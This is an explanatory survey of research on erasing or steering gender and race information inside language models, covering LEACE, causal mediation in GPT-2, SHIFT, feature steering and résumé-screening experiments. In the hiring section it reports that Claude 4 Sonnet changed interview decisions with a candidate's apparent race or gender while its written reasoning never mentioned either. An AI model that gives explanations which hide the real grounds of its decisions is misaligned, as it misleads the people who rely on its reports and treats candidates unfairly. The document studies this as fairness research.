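Developers can also train a network to stop outputting a concept, but the network may still represent it internally. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Because the features share so few dimensions, two of them can end up at opposite ends of the same axis. Samanta and colleagues arranged this for two features, A and B, and trained the network to suppress its output for B.

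No linear map can remove B in this arrangement and keep A. LEACE made B undetectable in the output, with an AUROC of 0.502, but it also more than doubled the squared error for A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440. If the two directions only nearly coincide, with a cosine of $\rho$ between them, a linear map can separate them but must stretch some vectors by at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

which is about 3.2 for a cosine of 0.95 or −0.95. A gender axis with male at one end and female at the other has the same geometry, so a linear edit that removes one removes both. When Samanta and colleagues let networks choose their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. This rose to 116 of 240 when they made the two features least likely to occur together.

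Training only the output stage suppressed B as thoroughly as LEACE did, without harming A. It had mostly pushed B's output below the detection threshold. Restoring only the constant added to that output raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815, and the network again detected 35.5 per cent of the cases where B was present, with a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent. A larger output is not enough to show that a network has recovered a concept, since another change increased the output for B but lowered the AUROC to 0.159 because the network now responded more strongly when B was absent.

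The representation could not change in that experiment, because Samanta and colleagues had fixed the stage that produces it. When they trained that stage too, the length of B's contribution to the four numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the constant no longer helped. B weakened partly because it interfered with the other 15 features. Training the network to reconstruct those features weakened B even when nothing penalised the network's output for B. More flexible classifiers could still detect traces of B in the four numbers.

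## Removing gender and race cues inside language models

A probe can find a direction for gender that the model never uses. To avoid this, some researchers start from a model's output, such as the choice between *he* and *she*, and trace which parts of the network influence it. Others remove gender or race cues from the network and check whether its decisions become fairer.

### Tracing gender through GPT-2

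Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used a method that separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. In a language model, the cause is a change of wording, and the intermediate is a neuron or an attention head.

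For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave *he* a probability of 3.1 per cent and *she* 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When Vig and colleagues replaced *nurse* with *man*, the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

To measure one neuron's part in this, they recorded its value at the word *man* and copied it into the run with *nurse*, changing nothing else. The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the ratio when the prompt contains *man* but the neuron keeps its value for *nurse*.

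They repeated this for 169 professions in 17 sentence templates. In GPT-2 Small, changing 4 per cent of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. To test attention heads, they changed *she* to *he* in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model must continue with either *was caring* or *was screaming*. Changing ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5, and one of the most influential heads linked the pronoun to the stereotypical noun.

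Changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3, while their individual effects added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, though some of it could come from measuring effects as ratios. If two neurons each multiply the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9, but together they multiply it by 100 and have an effect of 99, even though neither depends on the other. Vig and colleagues report that their results also hold with other measures, including a logarithmic one, so the use of ratios is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

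I think the choice of *man* is a more serious limitation.

 

Because *man* is male by definition, copying a neuron's value from it shows that the neuron can make the model write *he*, but not that the same neuron makes the model write *she* after *nurse*. The total effects are somewhat related to stereotypes, since their logarithms correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with crowd ratings of how gendered each profession is, but this correlation is not evidence about individual neurons.

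The pattern also varied between models. Two other models that predict the next word had attention effects concentrated in a few heads, while the results for BERT and similar models were mixed. None of the five models outside the GPT-2 family had the same sharp drop in neuron effects after the embedding layer. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) applies the method to GLIP, a model that processes images and text, by masking the people in a picture or replacing *man* and *woman* with *person*.

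### Deleting features by hand

Vig and colleagues located gender effects without removing them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) both located and removed such effects, using units that are easier to interpret than neurons. These units are directions, called features, found by a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few features chosen from a very large set. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as words about nursing.

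In symbols, the autoencoder splits a vector $x$ into

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Deleting a feature sets $f_i(x)$ to zero. Unlike a projection, this has no effect on vectors in which the feature is inactive, even if they have a component along $v_i$.

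Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on vectors from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses in the biographies dataset. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Concept erasure cannot help when only this data is available, because the gender labels are identical to the profession labels and LEACE would make profession as unreadable as gender.

Their method, SHIFT, replaces the missing labels with human judgement. It first estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's output, which produced a list of 67 features. A person then looked at the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made *husband* and *née* more likely, so the reviewer marked it for deletion. Another responded to *RN* and *nurse*, so the reviewer kept it. In all, 55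 of the 67 features were removed.

The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy at predicting profession among those four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
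| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT and retraining on the same one-sided data, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them using the gender labels.

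The result does not show that features work better than concept erasure in general. Marks and colleagues could have fitted LEACE to gender labels from other texts, such as biographies of lawyers and teachers, and applied it to the biographies of professors and nurses, but they did not make that comparison. Their autoencoders also failed to reproduce 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the vectors, and a person cannot inspect what that remainder contains.

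### Deleting words instead

The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too easy. Deleting ten features of the word embeddings gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent, close to the 88.5 per cent from deleting all 55 features. Deleting the other 45 gave 84 per cent, but accuracy for the worst group fell to 58.5 per cent. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the text and training a new classifier on the model's first layer, without an autoencoder, gave 93.7 per cent, with 89.2 per cent for the worst group.

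A reply in the comments accepts the main criticism and says SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. It also points out that SHIFT has an advantage, because reading the features can reveal a misleading correlation nobody had noticed, while deleting words requires someone to know which words are the problem.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and extended the test to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and to Amazon reviews. They score a deletion by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

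$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) \approx 0.86$ in the original experiment. Claude's judgements agreed only moderately with human ones, and it tended to miss features related to a concept. Deletion still improved the biased classifiers in both models. Karvonen and colleagues use the score to compare autoencoders and say they are not trying to improve on concept erasure.

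### Turning features up and down

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's vectors instead of deleting the feature. Multiples between −5 and 5 lowered the model's score only slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Multiples outside that range lowered it a lot.

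Within the safe range, the features did not always have the effects their names suggest. Turning up a feature called "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score on a standard test by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3 per cent and the age bias score by 17 per cent, without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

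Anthropic's explanation for the surprises is that features are named for the texts that activate them, and such a name need not match the feature's effect on the output. SHIFT's human judge relied on similar descriptions, but only for features already estimated to affect the classifier. Anthropic's study did not test setting a feature to zero, so it is weaker evidence about removal than about steering. In a small comparison on political questions, ordinary prompts had effects similar to those of steering, including similar side effects.

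### When instructions against bias fail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared prompts with internal editing as ways to reduce bias in hiring. Language models read 111 real information technology résumés and decided whether to interview each candidate. The researchers varied only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and measured bias as the difference in interview rates.

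Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs about fairness. The instructions worked when the prompts had little other context, and the average racial gap in the four open models was about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and over 11 points in Mistral Small.

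The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. Deleting the praise of diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size, so that praise does not seem to explain them. The experiments show that the instructions are fragile, but not why.

Asking for a short explanation before the decision seemed to help less when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The racial gap rose from close to zero to 7.4 points for Gemini, from 2.4 to 7.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 3.9 to 4.6 for GPT-4o. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. For one résumé, it treated long government experience as a strength under the name Tamika Williams and as a reason for rejection under the name Todd Baker.

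### Editing race and gender during hiring decisions

An instruction leaves a model's information about race and gender in place and asks the model to ignore it. Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise the information itself in four open models. To find the directions, they used short artificial scenarios from an earlier study, such as credit and hiring decisions, rather than the résumés. For each attribute and layer, they averaged the model's vectors for the two groups, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$. They divided each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation, $\sigma$, and rescaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $u$. The edit then moves every vector to the midpoint between the groups:

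$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

They subtracted one such term for race and one for gender, at every layer and every word fragment.

The midpoint matters when both groups' average components along $u$ are far from zero. If the averages are 10 and 12, the edit sets the component to 11, a small change for either group. An ordinary projection would set it to 0, a value the model may never have encountered. In early tests, setting the components to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

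The published formula for this edit does not generally achieve linear guardedness. Suppose the group averages differ by $(4, 6)$ and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. Dividing the difference by the standard deviations gives $(4, 3)$, which scales to the unit vector $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. After the edit, the averages still differ by $(-1.44, 1.92)$, which a linear classifier could use. Making the averages equal would require removing the direction $(4, 6)$ itself, or converting back to the original scale as LEACE does. Karvonen and Marks say they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to erase every trace of them.

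The table averages their results over the four instructions, using prompts that included Meta's description. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means the model favoured Black or female candidates.

| Model | Racial gap before | After | Gender gap before | After | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
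| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The large racial gaps nearly disappeared, even though the directions came from a different kind of text. But these averages hide some variation, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Gemma-3 12B's average gender gap of 0.7 points includes a gap of 5.4 points in favour of women with one instruction and 3.2 points in favour of men with another. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because there were so few résumés.

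The edit changed overall interview rates as well as the gap between groups. With the first instruction, Gemma-3 12B's interview rate had been 43 per cent for white candidates and 56 per cent for Black candidates. After the edit, the rates were 72 and 73 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but removing a preference for one group cannot explain why both rates rose so much. Together with the drop of 3.7 points on MMLU, this suggests that the edit disturbed other information in the model. Mistral shows less sign of such disturbance, since its general ability hardly changed, though its average interview rate fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

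In another test, the résumés had no names and indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni group. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black institutions, while Georgetown and Emory are mostly white. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the first pair by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured those from the second pair by 1.0 and 2.1 points. Deleting names from applications would not have prevented the original bias. The result suggests that the models inferred race from the colleges, because an edit using directions learned from explicit mentions of race and from names removed most of the effect.

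Other attempts to edit such attributes have had varying success. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan that erased a subspace for race from two smaller models. The erasure halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt template changed. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) builds steering vectors for race, gender, age and social class, using 50 datasets for each. Combining several vectors worked better than any single one in all three models tested. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (2025) extracts a gender vector without labelled data, by weighting texts according to the model's own probabilities, and uses a projection to reduce gender bias.

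### Less readable gender and fairer decisions

The hiring experiment changed a model's vectors and measured its decisions. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) instead made models behave more fairly by changing the training data, then measured how easily a probe could read gender from the vectors.

They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies. One version of the training data dropped examples so that each profession had equal numbers of men and women, another repeated examples to reach the same balance, and a third deleted names and gendered words. They then froze each model's internal layers and trained a new final classification layer. In the table, a higher readability score means a probe can extract gender more easily. The other columns give the correlation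 across professions between the accuracy gap and the share of women, which would ideally be 0.

| Training data | Readability of gender | Correlation | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by removing examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples made the model's behaviour much fairer by this measure, but gender remained about as readable as before. Training a new final layer brought most of the bias back. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing and recommend probing for gender before using a model. But one score, which measures whether predictions are equally reliable for men and women, improved from 9.45 to 1.22 and was still only 1.32 after retraining.

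Deleting gendered words had the opposite result. Gender became much harder to read from the model, yet the correlation barely fell. A model can therefore behave unfairly even when gender is hard to read from it, and high readability is better understood as a warning that bias may return. Readability and bias were more closely related in coreference resolution, where adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences reduced both. The performance gap fell from 6.6 points to 2.3 and rose only to 3.7 after retraining.

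One reason for the mixed results, according to *The Birth of Bias* (2022), is that internal debiasing can work only if the edited representation affects the model's behaviour. In the older type of language model it studies, gender was concentrated in a small part of the input embeddings, and changing the bias there also changed the bias in later tasks. Abdullah X's 2026 comparison of surnames and decisions fits this explanation, since a model can hold a strong association that has little influence on a particular decision.

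The hiring experiment is more direct evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it measures the models' decisions. But nobody retrained the models after the edit. If a company fine-tuned an edited model on its own hiring records, the model could learn to use whatever gender information remained, as RoBERTa's new final layers did.

### Erasing without demographic labels

Most methods for erasing gender or race from a language model need examples labelled with those attributes, which companies often don't have or aren't legally allowed to collect. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what people write about themselves. The data come from four question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange. The model's task is to predict whether an answer is helpful, but it may favour authors of a certain gender, country or reputation.

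Their method, H-SAL, turns each answer into a vector $x$ and its author's self-description into a vector $h$. It then computes how the two vary together:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^\top, \qquad \hat{x} = (I - U_k U_k^\top)\,x$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ directions in the answer vectors that vary most strongly with the self-descriptions, and the second formula projects them out. If $h$ were a gender label, this would be SAL, the orthogonal projection that Belrose and colleagues compared with LEACE. A self-description can cover several attributes at once and give many directions to remove, while a binary label gives only one.

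H-SAL depends on the self-descriptions revealing the attribute. Shao and colleagues prove a lower limit on how strongly two things must be related if both are related to a third. In the most favourable case, where the relevant directions line up exactly, two correlations of $a$ and $b$ guarantee a third of at least

$$\max\left\{0,\; ab - \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}\right\}$$

If two variables each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. If each correlation is only 0.7, the two variables could be uncorrelated. Moderately informative profiles may still help, but they aren't guaranteed to.

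In many of the tests, H-SAL reduced differences between groups, sometimes by more than erasure with explicit labels did, though possibly with lower accuracy. Some of that loss may be hard to avoid. For example, one author in the data mentions a degree in linguistics and answers questions about English. Removing what the answer shares with that description could remove evidence of expertise along with clues to nationality. The comparison with explicit labels is less reliable for gender, because the researchers inferred the gender labels from display names.

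### Subspaces in models of images and text

Models that connect images with text have similar problems, and some debiasing methods replace the individual coordinates most correlated with an attribute. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhao, Li and colleagues, reports that replacing coordinates leaves some bias behind, disturbs other features and transfers poorly between datasets. It finds that the bias is spread across a few linear subspaces. If gender lies along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, for example, neutralising the second coordinate leaves part of the gender difference in the first and also deletes anything else the second encodes.

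Their method removes the whole subspace that linear classifiers can use to predict the attribute, then adds back a neutral average, much as the hiring edit moves vectors to a midpoint. They tested it on image classification, image search and image generation. It improved on the best earlier method by an average of 18.5 per cent across four measures of fairness, with little loss in performance.
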